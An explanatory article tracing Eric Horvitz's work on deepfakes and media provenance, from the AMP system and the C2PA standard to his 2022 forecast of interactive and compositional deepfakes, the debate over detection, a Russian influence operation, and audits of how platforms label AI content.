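# Eric Horvitz on deepfakes, synthetic media and content provenance

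## 2019 to 2021: from a question at Davos to a standard for certifying media

Eric Horvitz is a computer scientist and the Chief Scientific Officer of Microsoft. Since 2019 he has worked with colleagues on ways to certify the provenance of photographs, recordings and videos, which is their origin and editing history. In 2022 he warned of new kinds of deepfake. A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that shows something that did not happen. In 2019 the familiar kinds were face swaps and clips altered to make politicians appear to say things they had not said. Synthetic media is the wider term for anything that AI generates or modifies, whether or not it is meant to deceive.

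### The question at Davos

In a February 2021 post on Microsoft's blog, Horvitz described how the work began. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019, he reviewed several deepfakes of political leaders with the director of a major news organisation, who asked him directly, "What can we do?" Soon afterwards, Horvitz sketched an answer on the back of an envelope. His solution required a watermark (a hidden signal in the picture or sound) to tag content, strong security, and a way to store and track legitimate changes to a file.

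He took the sketch to colleagues at Microsoft Research. Henrique Malvar was an expert in signal processing and compression. Paul England had developed the Trusted Platform Module, a security technology for encrypting devices. Cédric Fournet and Manuel Costa led work on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source software for running fast blockchains among a known group of members. Horvitz set them a "glass-to-glass" goal, meaning that the pixels on the viewer's screen should properly represent the light that enters the camera. He also asked whether a system could give any file a "pass" or a "fail", depending on whether someone had changed it beyond normal post-production and transmission. The group spent hours at a whiteboard proposing designs and attacking them. With help from the security researcher Jay Stokes, the engineer Andrew Jenks and others, they developed AMP, short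 for Authentication of Media via Provenance.

### Why not just detect the fakes?

The obvious alternative was software that detects fakes. *AMP*, a paper England, Malvar and colleagues presented at a multimedia conference in 2021, grants that detection may help in the short term but calls it "destined to fail". It argues that fakes keep getting better and that soon neither people nor algorithms will reliably tell them from real footage.

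An earlier preprint, *AMP* (2020), helps explain why they thought so. It surveys detectors that looked for faces that failed to blink, colours that a camera sensor would not produce, or inconsistent head poses. Each depends on a flaw in the current generation of tools that their developers can fix. The process can even be automated. *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing* (Aythora, Burke-Agüero and colleagues, 2020), which Horvitz co-wrote with broadcasters, points to generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fakes while another tries to detect them. A good detector can replace the second network and be used to train the first.

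This is a forecast, and neither paper tests it. In September 2020 Burt and Horvitz, in *New steps to combat disinformation*, called it inevitable that deepfakes would beat conventional detection, but in the same post they launched a detector, Video Authenticator, for use around that year's US election. It gave each frame of a video a percentage chance of manipulation, based on blending boundaries and faint greyscale traces. The case for provenance needs only a weaker premise, which Burt and Horvitz also state: every detector misses some fakes, so publishers need another way to vouch for what is real. However, provenance cannot show whether unsigned media is real or fake. England and colleagues accept this limit. AMP does not look for fakes, and they suggest that detectors could run alongside it.

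### Hashes, signatures, watermarks and fingerprints

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. AMP uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit code from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. Anyone who has the original's hash can therefore tell whether a copy matches it exactly.

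The hash alone does not show who published the file, so a digital signature is needed for that. The signer keeps a secret key and gives out a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a code from some data, and anyone can use the public key to check who made the code and that the data has not changed since. An organisation that has checked the signer's identity issues a certificate linking the public key to a name such as "BBC". Web browsers rely on the same kind of certificate, known as X.509, for secure sites.

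Together, these form a manifest, a signed record of a media file's source and edits, tied to the file by its hash.

Recompressing a video means its hash no longer matches, even though a viewer sees no difference. The technical page of Microsoft's *Project Origin* site explains that this strictness prevents an attacker from making a different file that fits the manifest, but also means that harmless processing breaks the link. Engineers have two looser tools for such cases. An imperceptible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that a detector can read, often an identifier that points to a stored manifest. A fingerprint, or soft hash, is a code computed from how the media looks or sounds. It adds nothing to the file and stays nearly the same after small changes. Either tool can recognise a recompressed copy, but neither can show that every detail is intact.

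### One news video through AMP

Hashing a whole file and signing the hash would nearly be enough to authenticate a photograph, but it fails for a news video that a broadcaster publishes online. The player starts after a few seconds, long before it has the whole file to hash, and viewers jump back and forth. Streaming sites keep several encodings of each video and switch between them as the connection speed changes. Content delivery networks, the companies that store copies of media close to viewers, often re-encode what they carry, which changes the bits and can drop the data field that held the signature.

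AMP deals with this by checking the video in smaller pieces and letting one manifest cover several versions. The broadcaster first encodes the video at various quality levels, producing versions that England and colleagues call facsimiles. It then adds the watermark before computing any hashes, because watermarking changes the file. Next it cuts each facsimile into chunks of, say, ten seconds and hashes each chunk, which gives sixty hashes per version. The manifest lists the hashes in order, together with the publisher's name, the title, the media type and a copyright notice.

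For long videos the list of hashes gets bulky, so AMP can arrange them as a Merkle tree. If a video has eight chunks, the bottom row holds their eight hashes. The software joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get a row of four, then repeats the process to get a row of two. The manifest need only contain that row of two. To check chunk 1, the player hashes it, joins the result with the hash of chunk 2 and hashes again, then joins that with the combined hash of chunks 3 and 4, hashes once more, and compares the outcome with the first entry in the manifest. The two extra hashes it needs travel inside the video stream next to the chunk, so the player can start checking at once instead of waiting for half the file.

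The broadcaster then signs the manifest and registers it on a ledger run on CCF. The ledger stores the manifest's hash with the broadcaster's signature over that hash and the copyright notice. The notice gives the industry a legal basis for acting against people who register misleading manifests. CCF runs on several machines, inside protected areas of the processor that are meant to stay secure even if the cloud company operating the machines is compromised. A consortium of media organisations can vote on its rules. The broadcaster gets a signed receipt, which anyone can check against the manifest and the ledger's public key without contacting the ledger. Nobody can delete an entry, so a broadcaster that wants to withdraw a manifest has to add a revocation, after which AMP's database drops the manifest.

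Finally, the broadcaster uploads the manifest to that database and puts the video online. When someone plays it, the browser hashes the chunks as they arrive, uses those hashes to look up the manifest, checks the broadcaster's signature and the ledger's receipt, and shows the result. The team built an extension for Chrome and Edge that did this for videos on YouTube. A match produced a green check mark; otherwise the icon stayed blank. According to the preprint, the extension had to download a second copy of the video because the player's own requests did not correspond to AMP's chunks.

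That demonstration worked without help from YouTube because the manifest was detached, meaning it was stored in AMP's database and not in the video file. England and colleagues saw this as the near-term arrangement. In the long run they wanted manifests embedded in the media stream, which would need changes to browser standards. They modified a version of the Edge browser to show how embedding might work.

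If a delivery network re-encodes the video after publication, its chunks have new hashes and no longer match the broadcaster's manifest. In AMP, the network can sign a new manifest with a back-pointer, which is the identifier of the broadcaster's original manifest. An editor who cuts three clips into one report can point back to all three. But England and colleagues write that a back-pointer is only a statement by the signer. The supposed copy could be unrelated to the original, so a viewer should believe the link only as far as they trust whoever signed the new manifest.

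AMP's practical answer to Horvitz's pass-or-fail question is more modest than the question. Its manifests include no automatic test for whether an edit is acceptable. Instead, somebody signs for the edit and becomes accountable for it. It is hard to see how an automatic test could have worked. Aythora and colleagues note that "shallow fakes", such as a clip slowed down to mislead, can be technically very similar to harmless processing.

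If the network signs nothing, the player falls back on the watermark. It reads an identifier and a web address from the watermark, checks the signature that comes with them, and queries the publisher about the original. England and colleagues intended the watermark to be fragile, so that it would survive light processing but become unreadable when someone replaces part of the content.

### How fast, how audible, how secure

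England and colleagues wanted a ledger that could take a billion entries a day, or about 11,600 a second. With seven machines in a single cloud region, theirs handled 30,013 a second with an average delay of 164 milliseconds. Spreading the machines over the eastern US and western Europe hardly changed the rate (30,500) and raised the delay to 248 milliseconds. They also compared CCF with other ledgers:

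| Ledger | Entries per second | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| CCF, three machines in Microsoft's own data centre | 52,798 | 0.13 seconds |
| Hyperledger Fabric 2.2, same set-up | 1,726 | 0.83 seconds |
| Hyperledger Fabric 2.1 | 3,534 | 8.5 seconds |
| Quorum | 1,650 | 0.5 seconds |
| Libra | 562 | 53 seconds |
| Ethereum | 15 | 1 hour |

Only the top two rows are directly comparable, because the team took the rest from other publications or from the makers' own figures. The thirtyfold gap between the top two on the same hardware is still large, and the ledger looks fast enough.

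The storage estimate is less reliable. England and colleagues assume 10,000 publishers that each upload a hundred ten-minute videos a day, with delivery networks making 99 variants of each. That produces 22 billion original chunks a year, or 2.2 trillion with the variants. They estimate that the index for all known chunks would take 1.4 terabytes and fit on one machine. At their 64 bytes per entry, though, 1.4 terabytes holds only the 22 billion originals, and the full set needs about 140 terabytes. The one-machine claim is therefore wrong on their own numbers, but the design can still work because, as they explain, the index splits easily across machines. In their tests, lookups took about a third of a second, and storing a manifest took between 6 and 48 seconds for videos of roughly 30 to 45 minutes.

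The watermark has the least evidence behind it. By 2021 the team had built it for sound only and left pictures and video to future research. They measured how much it distorted the audio of four YouTube videos, on a computed scale from 0 (no distortion) to −4 (high distortion), and got averages of −0.74, −0.99, −1.26 and −1.51. They say preliminary experiments revealed no audible distortion, but they give no results from listeners. A fragile watermark is useful only if it survives compression and vanishes after a malicious edit, and they do not report how often theirs did either.

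AMP's threat model sets out what its design assumes about attackers. England and colleagues assume that the computers of honest publishers, distributors and viewers, AMP's web service, the protected processor areas and the CCF software are all secure, and that SHA-256 and the signature method are sound. Near the end of the paper they list five ways to attack AMP: flaws in Intel's SGX (the processor protection they used), cryptographic failures including stolen signing keys, interception of traffic, malware on the systems of publishers, networks or viewers, and malware in AMP's own service. The threat model excludes all of these except interception. Such exclusions are normal in a systems paper, but they matter for news because a thief with a broadcaster's signing key could sign a deepfake in the broadcaster's name, and it would pass the signature check.

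### Project Origin and C2PA

A provenance system is of little use if only one company adopts it, and Microsoft found partners through the Partnership on AI, a forum that hosted a working group on AI and media integrity. According to Aythora and colleagues, the teams behind three separate projects learned of each other largely through the forum's events, notably a meeting in London in May 2019: Microsoft's AMP, The New York Times's News Provenance Project, and a joint effort of the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada. In 2020 the four organisations set up Project Origin to apply provenance to news, with AMP as its technical base. The Times contributed user research, which had found that readers trust familiar details such as date, place and source more than descriptions of a technical process.

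That July, the Trusted News Initiative, a group of publishers and platforms including Facebook, Google and Twitter, agreed to engage with the technology. The EBU's *Trusted News Initiative steps up global fight against disinformation* (2020) quoted Horvitz on the aim of "end-to-end authentication of news and information".

The partners had to decide what to show for media with no manifest. Pictures on the overview page of Microsoft's *Project Origin* site have green and red seals. Aythora and colleagues were more careful and wanted a neutral signal wherever provenance was unknown, because that would be most of the time in the early years, and a warning on every unsigned video would punish small publishers who had not yet joined.

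Project Origin also covered only part of the path from camera to screen. It started at the publisher and relied on the newsroom's own standards for everything before publication. The Content Authenticity Initiative, led by the software company Adobe, was working on the earlier part, from the camera through the editing software. The two efforts came together in February 2021, when Microsoft and the BBC joined Adobe, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and Truepic, a photo-verification company, to found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open standard under the same name.

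Much of AMP is recognisable in that standard. The first C2PA specification uses signed manifests, hashes that tie them to the file, chunk-by-chunk checking for MP4 video, and manifests that can be stored outside the file. AMP's back-pointers became "ingredients", the earlier works that went into a new one, and their manifests are carried with the new work.

C2PA's core specification left out the ledger. C2PA did not want to require cloud storage, so a manifest normally sits inside the file, and an outside time-stamp authority confirms when the signature existed. This design lacks AMP's public, auditable list of everything registered, but people can use it offline and without joining a consortium's service. In August 2024, C2PA (2024) still listed ledgers among its work beyond the core specification. C2PA also changed the purpose of the watermark. AMP meant a missing watermark to suggest tampering,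 whereas C2PA uses a watermark or fingerprint only to help find a lost manifest and forbids using either in place of the hash. The first specification did not yet include any approved method for making them.

### What a valid manifest proves

In C2PA's own example, a camera writes a set of statements about a photograph, called assertions, which give details of the camera, a thumbnail and the hash of the image. It lists them in a "claim", signs the claim, and embeds all of this in the JPEG file as a manifest. Because the manifest sits inside the file it has to hash, C2PA leaves the manifest's own bytes out of the calculation. If the photographer later crops the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a new manifest that records the crop and names the original as an ingredient.

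To check the file, a program finds the latest manifest and verifies its signature and the certificate behind it. The program uses the time-stamp to confirm that the certificate was valid when the manifest was signed; without a time-stamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires. The program then checks the assertions, hashes the image again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. Version 2.3 of the standard (C2PA, 2026) bases trust on the identity of the signer, and C2PA maintains a list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. C2PA's public name for these manifests is Content Credentials.

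If everything matches, the viewer knows only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA (2025) states that Content Credentials make no judgement on whether provenance data is "true", and Aythora and colleagues had likewise stressed that a proven link between a news story and its publisher does not endorse the story. A broadcaster that films a staged protest in good faith will still produce a valid manifest. The signer may also be a camera or an editing program rather than a person. A genuine file may lack a manifest because its maker never used the system or because a platform removed the manifest.

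The history in a manifest can also be incomplete. Someone may edit a picture with software that doesn't record the changes, and a newsroom may then sign the result. C2PA holds that people can still trust such a file based on their trust in the latest signer, so the newsroom vouches for edits it may never have seen.

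## 2022: the paper on interactive and compositional deepfakes

C2PA released the first version of its standard in January 2022. That May, Horvitz's written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (Horvitz, 2022), described the fakes he expected next. Forgers would mix deepfakes into real events as they unfolded. Live imposters would appear in video meetings, controlled by a person at first and later perhaps talking on their own.

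He also described damage that had already begun. A fake video had appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy calling for Ukraine to surrender, and people were dismissing genuine images of atrocities as fake. Liars can dismiss real evidence this way when everyone knows that fakes are easy to make, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

Later that year, in *On the Horizon*, Horvitz (2022) developed both predictions for researchers in multimodal interaction, who build systems that combine speech, gesture and gaze. The paper is a forecast, with no experiments. Horvitz cites existing research to argue that the necessary components are available or nearly so, then describes what someone could build from them. He writes that people had so far made deepfakes as one-off productions, and he expected two new kinds. An interactive deepfake is a live impersonation that responds to the people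 it is talking to. A compositional deepfake is a planned set of deepfakes interleaved with real and staged events to support a false story.

### Interactive deepfakes

Some of the components were already several years old. Face2Face, a 2016 research prototype, tracked an actor's face and transferred the pose, mouth movements and expressions to video of someone else, including well-known politicians, on an ordinary PC. Voice conversion, which turns one speaker's words into another person's voice, was older still, and by 2018 researchers could clone a voice from a few samples. "Neural voice puppetry" links voice and face by generating facial movements that match the audio. Horvitz cites a time of 5 milliseconds for generating a photorealistic face from audio on a consumer graphics card. Video at 30 frames a second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame, so this step was already fast enough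 for a live call.

In the simplest arrangement he considers, a person controls the fake like a puppeteer, and software supplies the face and voice. Every call therefore needs a human impersonator.

Full automation would remove that limit. An avatar in a large meeting may only have to greet people, nod, laugh when others laugh, and look at whoever is speaking. Simple dialogue software could add responses to particular triggers, such as a call for a vote. Real conversation is harder, because the software must work out who is addressing whom and when a speaker is about to let someone else speak. Horvitz had published on this problem with Dan Bohus in 2011.

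He also describes a mixed arrangement in which software handles routine behaviour and alerts a human to take over if it detects signs of confusion or complexity. An attacker could insert a fake into a genuine call by copying a participant's background, and keep it there just long enough to agree to a proposal. Staged background events could make the fake more convincing. Horvitz's examples include an avatar that reacts to nearby explosions, and a call meant to persuade the public that a dead leader is alive and in command.

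### Compositional deepfakes

Horvitz presents the basic pattern as a diagram. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fuel depot burns down and, a week later, a minister resigns for unrelated health reasons. A forger makes two recordings, dated to the days in between, in which the minister appears to discuss the fire with an arsonist. After the resignation, someone stages a break-in at the minister's office that seems to complete the story. Anyone who checks will find that the fire, the resignation and the break-in all happened. Horvitz calls the resulting false account a synthetic history.

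Horvitz thinks a synthetic history could win out over a true one because it explains more. People like causes that tie events together, and he cites research on cognitive biases and on conspiracy beliefs, which some scholars think spread more easily when a society seems to be in crisis. This is the least supported step in the paper, because he writes that it is "not hard to imagine" synthetic histories out-competing true ones but cites no test of whether they do.

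The planning would continue after release. Using methods from online commerce, a campaign could test its story on small groups first, tell different populations different versions, watch how they react, and add new fakes or staged events anywhere on the timeline.

It could also begin long before release. In pre-positioning, a propagandist leaves material somewhere obscure and promotes it once events make it useful. Horvitz's example is the false claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons. It appeared on YouTube in November 2021 as part of a Russian television series. When Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, ten news sites under Russian control or influence cited it as a known finding "from last year", and social media accounts then amplified it. This is a real case of pre-positioning, but the paper mentions no deepfake in it.

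Some operations need to work only briefly. Horvitz suggests that attackers could disrupt power or communications, with an innocent explanation ready for the disruption, so that nobody can check the false story until it has had its effect.

### Adversarial generative explanation

Horvitz asks whether software could plan propaganda, which people have always written by hand. He calls the hypothetical tool adversarial generative explanation, or AGE. Its user would supply the recent events that the propaganda must account for, the false belief to promote, a budget and a deadline. The software would search through combinations of real events, deepfakes and staged events for a story that plausibly links them. It would then score each candidate story on a simulated audience, a psychological model of how the target population forms beliefs.

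The software would produce a synthetic history with a list of recommended fakes and events, then monitor public reaction and revise the plan once the campaign was running. Horvitz also describes a smaller version, "causal in-painting", by analogy with image tools that fill in part of a picture. It would look for the single invented event that best makes a false story coherent.

He says only that such tools "may one day" exist, and argues that they are feasible by citing separate lines of research in causal reasoning, commonsense inference and the psychology of persuasion. The simulated audience looks like the weakest part, because the search depends on an accurate score and the propaganda research he cites offers qualitative models.

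### The warning and the defences

Horvitz's best-known phrase is "post-epistemic world", meaning one in which people cannot tell fact from fiction. He writes that "in the absence of mitigations" the new deepfakes threaten to move society "closer to" such a world. He gives no date or probability, though he mentions children and grandchildren. This makes his warning hard to refute, but he also did not predict collapse.

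He lists eight kinds of mitigation. He does not always say which threat each one addresses, but this is usually clear from what it does.

| Defence | What Horvitz proposes | Main threat it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | Trusted reporters on the scene, and citizens filming from several angles with certified times and places | Synthetic histories |
| Media literacy | Teaching people the tactics before they meet them | Synthetic histories and the liar's dividend |
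| Authenticity protocols | Live tests of knowledge or skill, and multifactor identity checks for meetings | Interactive deepfakes |
| Provenance | Signed manifests, public ledgers, and real-time versions for calls | Altered or backdated media, and live impersonation |
| Watermarks and fingerprints | Durable marks on synthetic media | Satire or art that people mistake for real footage |
| Campaign detection | Watching known propagandists for pre-positioned content and sequences of fakes | Compositional deepfakes |
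| Regulation | Legal penalties that still protect free speech, and restraint by laboratories over their strongest tools | Both kinds of deepfake |
| Red-teaming | Attacking each defence to find its flaws | Failures in the other defences |

The live test is the most direct way to expose an imposter, but a human puppeteer who has researched the person being impersonated may pass it. An identity check through a separate, secure channel looks stronger because it does not depend on how convincing the impersonation is.

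Provenance helps against backdating. Horvitz notes that public ledgers make it hard to backdate new material, and the time-stamps in C2PA manifests also help. Pre-positioning gets around this defence because the file really was online months earlier, as an accurate time-stamp would confirm. Staged events also get around it because the footage of them is genuine. Defence against compositional deepfakes therefore depends mostly on journalism and campaign detection, and Horvitz says little about how to detect a campaign beyond "new tracking tools" and vigilance.

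### Must detection fail?

Horvitz relies on these other defences because he believes software will not be able to spot individual fakes. His argument uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair a generator with a detector and which Aythora and colleagues had already cited in 2020. Both parts improve as they train, so he concludes that "neither pattern recognition techniques nor humans will be able to reliably recognize deepfakes."

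There is a limiting case in which he is right. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) gives a short proof. Let p(x) be the probability density of an image x among real pictures and q(x) its density among generated ones. Let r and f be the shares of real and fake images in the pool. The probability that a given image is real is then

r·p(x) / (r·p(x) + f·q(x)).

If q equals p for every image, they cancel and the answer is always r. No detector can then do better than always guessing the more common class, which is right half the time in an evenly split pool. If p and q differ at all, some detector can be right more than half the time in such a pool.

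GAN training does not guarantee that generators reach this limit. A generator learns to fool the detector it trains against, but a different detector may detect flaws that the first one missed. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a detector identified images from two GANs almost perfectly, so Horvitz's argument fails even for some of the generators it describes.

Many later generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. Their basic training doesn't involve fooling a detector, so the mechanism in his argument is missing, but they may still be harder to catch. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) compares a GAN and a diffusion model that both animate faces, and finds the diffusion output closer to real video on two standard measures. It links this result to ½(1 − TV), the lowest error rate any detector can achieve on an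 even mix of real and fake. TV is the total variation distance between the real and fake distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The link is shaky because the two measures compare summary statistics of the images and videos, and a better score does not guarantee a smaller TV.

Practical results are mixed. In *AdaptPrompt* (2025), an older detector trained on images from one GAN classified only 57% of images correctly on diffusion test sets and 52% on sets from commercial tools, which is close to chance. Training on diffusion images restored most of the lost accuracy, and the retrained detectors still recognised GAN images. The detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* scored at least 0.999 on every latent-diffusion generator tested, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These generators draw a compressed version of the picture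 and then decode it. On Hourglass, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, the score fell to 0.856. The detector had probably learned partly to spot traces of the decoding step, though its developers had not yet tested this.

The GAN argument does not prove that detection must fail. The evidence supports the weaker claim that detectors can do very well on familiar kinds of generator and much worse on a new kind. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report that Horvitz co-wrote, is closer to this view than the 2022 paper was. It describes a continual "cat-and-mouse" race and concludes that detectors can help but cannot give high-confidence assurance.

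### Have interactive deepfakes arrived?

Young and colleagues point to VASA-1, a research system that animates a talking face from audio in real time, and to DeepFaceLive, a publicly available program on GitHub that swaps faces during streams and video calls.

Criminals are using AI to impersonate people. US authorities charged three people over a $129 million fraud that used voice and video deepfakes of chief executives and lawyers (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), which appears to cover the same case in Australian dollars, lists hospitals and banks among the alleged victims. An Italian bank, whose chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer, lost nearly €100 million to what Fadilpašić (2026) calls an AI messaging scam in *Italy's top bank hit by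 an AI messaging scam*.

These sums are large, but they are limited evidence for Horvitz's forecast. His definition requires a fake that responds to its victim live, and the totals do not separate such fakes from recorded clips or messages, which can also persuade someone to transfer money. The totals also do not show that any fake ran without a human controller. Horvitz's Senate testimony presented human-controlled fakes as the nearer prospect, and they seem more plausible now than autonomous ones.

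Abdullahi (2026), in *Microsoft Teams Is Getting a New Way to Spot Deepfake Impostors*, reported that Microsoft planned to add deepfake warnings from outside suppliers to Teams meetings in November 2026. This approach differs from the 2022 paper's remedies for live impersonation, which were challenges, identity checks and real-time provenance. Detection is easier to deploy, though, because the person on the other end of the call doesn't have to do anything.

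### A Russian operation in Latin America

In January 2026, Young and colleagues still wrote that compositional deepfakes "will surface". That October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a possible case, a Russian operation that the company named Dark Clark. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

The operators ran a front called the Social Research Center and hired local researchers who apparently did not know who employed them. They also used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and write scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off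 water to La Paz. The government denied this, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

An episode in Peru comes closest to Horvitz's idea. The operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entry, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

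This has several of the ingredients: a staged event, a real historical grievance, fakes timed to real protests, and an institution built in advance to look independent. But the Peruvian story needed no deepfake, because the event was real. Lautman (2026) notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that, by the operators' own account, schools sent back photographs. A camera with Content Credentials would have correctly certified such pictures. Elsewhere the fakes supported separate claims about separate countries, and the published accounts describe no chain of backdated recordings that built up one synthetic history.

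OpenAI also found that AI-generated fakes made up a minority of the work, and that the operation closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age. Dark Clark is better described as old-fashioned composition with some AI-generated fakes added. It shows that people will stage events and run fronts, as Horvitz's forecast requires, but it does not yet show deepfakes playing a central part in such a plan.

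### Do better fakes change more minds?

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), the sceptics Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that a small minority of people consumed most of them, largely because the stories suited views they already held. If demand is the limit, extra supply finds few new readers. Better quality also adds little, because a willing audience will accept a real photograph with a false caption.

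OpenAI's findings from 2026 mostly fit the sceptics' view that an operation's reach depends on distribution. The company rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they reach into public discussion, and Johnson reports that few get above 1 or 2. Dark Clark got a 5, the first that OpenAI had reported, and an Iranian operation got a 4. Both placed material in established outlets, and NPR reports that campaigns of this type seemed to reach more people than those built on fake social media accounts. The Iranian operators published almost 100 articles under seven invented names, while their social media comments attracted few likes or replies.

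This evidence is limited because OpenAI can only rate operations that it finds, so a very successful one may be missing. The ratings also measure reach, and an official denial shows that a claim spread but doesn't prove that anyone believed it.

Horvitz could reply that better quality helps content get distributed. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the language of the Iranian articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, and that a similar operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier. Horvitz could add that the 2022 paper is about more than realism, since a planner who tests different stories on different groups is trying to find and serve existing demand. This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on tailored synthetic histories working better than ordinary propaganda, and neither the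 paper nor the Russian case shows that they do. The sceptics have the better evidence on mass persuasion so far.

Their argument matters much less for fraud, where an imposter needs to convince only one person with access to the money. It also has little effect on the liar's dividend, because a liar can dismiss real footage if people think fakes are common, even if no one has believed a fake. Hany Farid, a deepfake researcher, thinks fakes make up half of what people widely view online, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). Even if that estimate is too high, people who accept it have a reason to doubt genuine videos.

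## 2024 to 2026: wide adoption, and what platforms do with the labels

In early February 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google announced that they would support Content Credentials. On February 9, Horvitz (2024), in *Together*, compared a manifest to a wax seal on an envelope, a sign that the contents are authentic and unaltered. C2PA had grown to nearly 100 companies in three years, but Horvitz wrote that no single solution exists for deceptive content. He suggested pairing manifests with imperceptible watermarks, which can survive a screenshot, but warned that an attacker can keep altering an image until a detector no longer finds the watermark.

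Comparing a manifest to a wax seal suits a broadcaster, which wants the manifest to reach the viewer intact. But the new supporters made AI generators or ran platforms where people posted the results, and a generator's manifest labels the picture as AI-made. When a news photograph loses its manifest, viewers can't use it to confirm where the photograph came from. An AI image that loses its manifest can pass for a photograph, so anyone who wants to deceive people has a reason to remove it.

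### Adoption by late 2026

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support the standard, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and Adobe builds it into its Creative Cloud software. In 2025, Sony's PXW-Z300 became the first camcorder to support it, according to Kodera's Japanese article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (2026). Google's Pixel 10 phone also signs its pictures.

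OpenAI began adding manifests to its images in 2024 and later added them to videos from its generator, Sora. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes three changes announced in May 2026. The company joined C2PA's conformance programme, which is meant to help platforms read its manifests and pass them on. It began adding SynthID, Google DeepMind's imperceptible watermark, to images. It also previewed a public tool that checks a file for both signals and gives no verdict if it finds neither. In 2024, Horvitz had recommended pairing manifests with watermarks. OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July and began to cover text in the EU in October.

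Microsoft now marks office documents as well as pictures. As of December 2026, Microsoft (2026) lists three markers for Microsoft 365:

- Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that its Copilot assistant creates can carry a C2PA manifest. The standard does not yet support Office's editing and co-authoring, so the manifest may disappear once someone edits the file.
- A separate identifier inside the document survives editing in Microsoft 365. It shows that someone used an AI-enabled Office product, but does not establish that AI wrote any particular passage.
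- An imperceptible watermark in AI-generated text travels with the text when someone copies it, though rewriting can remove it.

All three are meant for software to read and put no visible label on the page, so people need a tool to check a file. In August 2026, after new laws had begun to require such tools, the online publication Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for them at 13 AI companies. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven had no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

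### One AI video, from generator to feed

Most people will never open a checking tool, so they depend on the platform where they see a video. Nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for Content Credentials or similar signals in uploads, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

On September 21, 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how platforms label files from ten AI tools. One file was a realistic video of a person walking down a street, made with OpenAI's model. They confirmed that it held a valid manifest and a SynthID watermark, then posted it from an empty account on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. After 24 hours, Instagram and X had labelled it as AI-generated, but TikTok and YouTube had not.

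Platforms usually discard the manifest when they process the upload. The team downloaded its test posts where the platforms allowed it and found most of the original signals gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own tools could read. A label therefore appears only if the platform reads the manifest before discarding it and then decides to tell viewers. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. If a viewer saves the clip and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may receive no manifest at all. TikTok partly addresses this by adding its own AI label, with a C2PA manifest, to the files that users download.

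### How often platforms label AI content

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a small test with a Sora video that carried a manifest. All eight platforms removed the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to click to open.

Indicator ran a larger audit that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos, and the platforms correctly labelled 169. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

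| Test | Uploads | Labelled as AI or synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, autumn 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 items, five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads on four platforms | 36 (61%): Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

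The best evidence of progress is Indicator's comparison of its own two audits, in which every platform except Instagram improved. Instagram's apparent rise from 14% in March to 82% in September is less certain because the two figures come from different teams that used different files.

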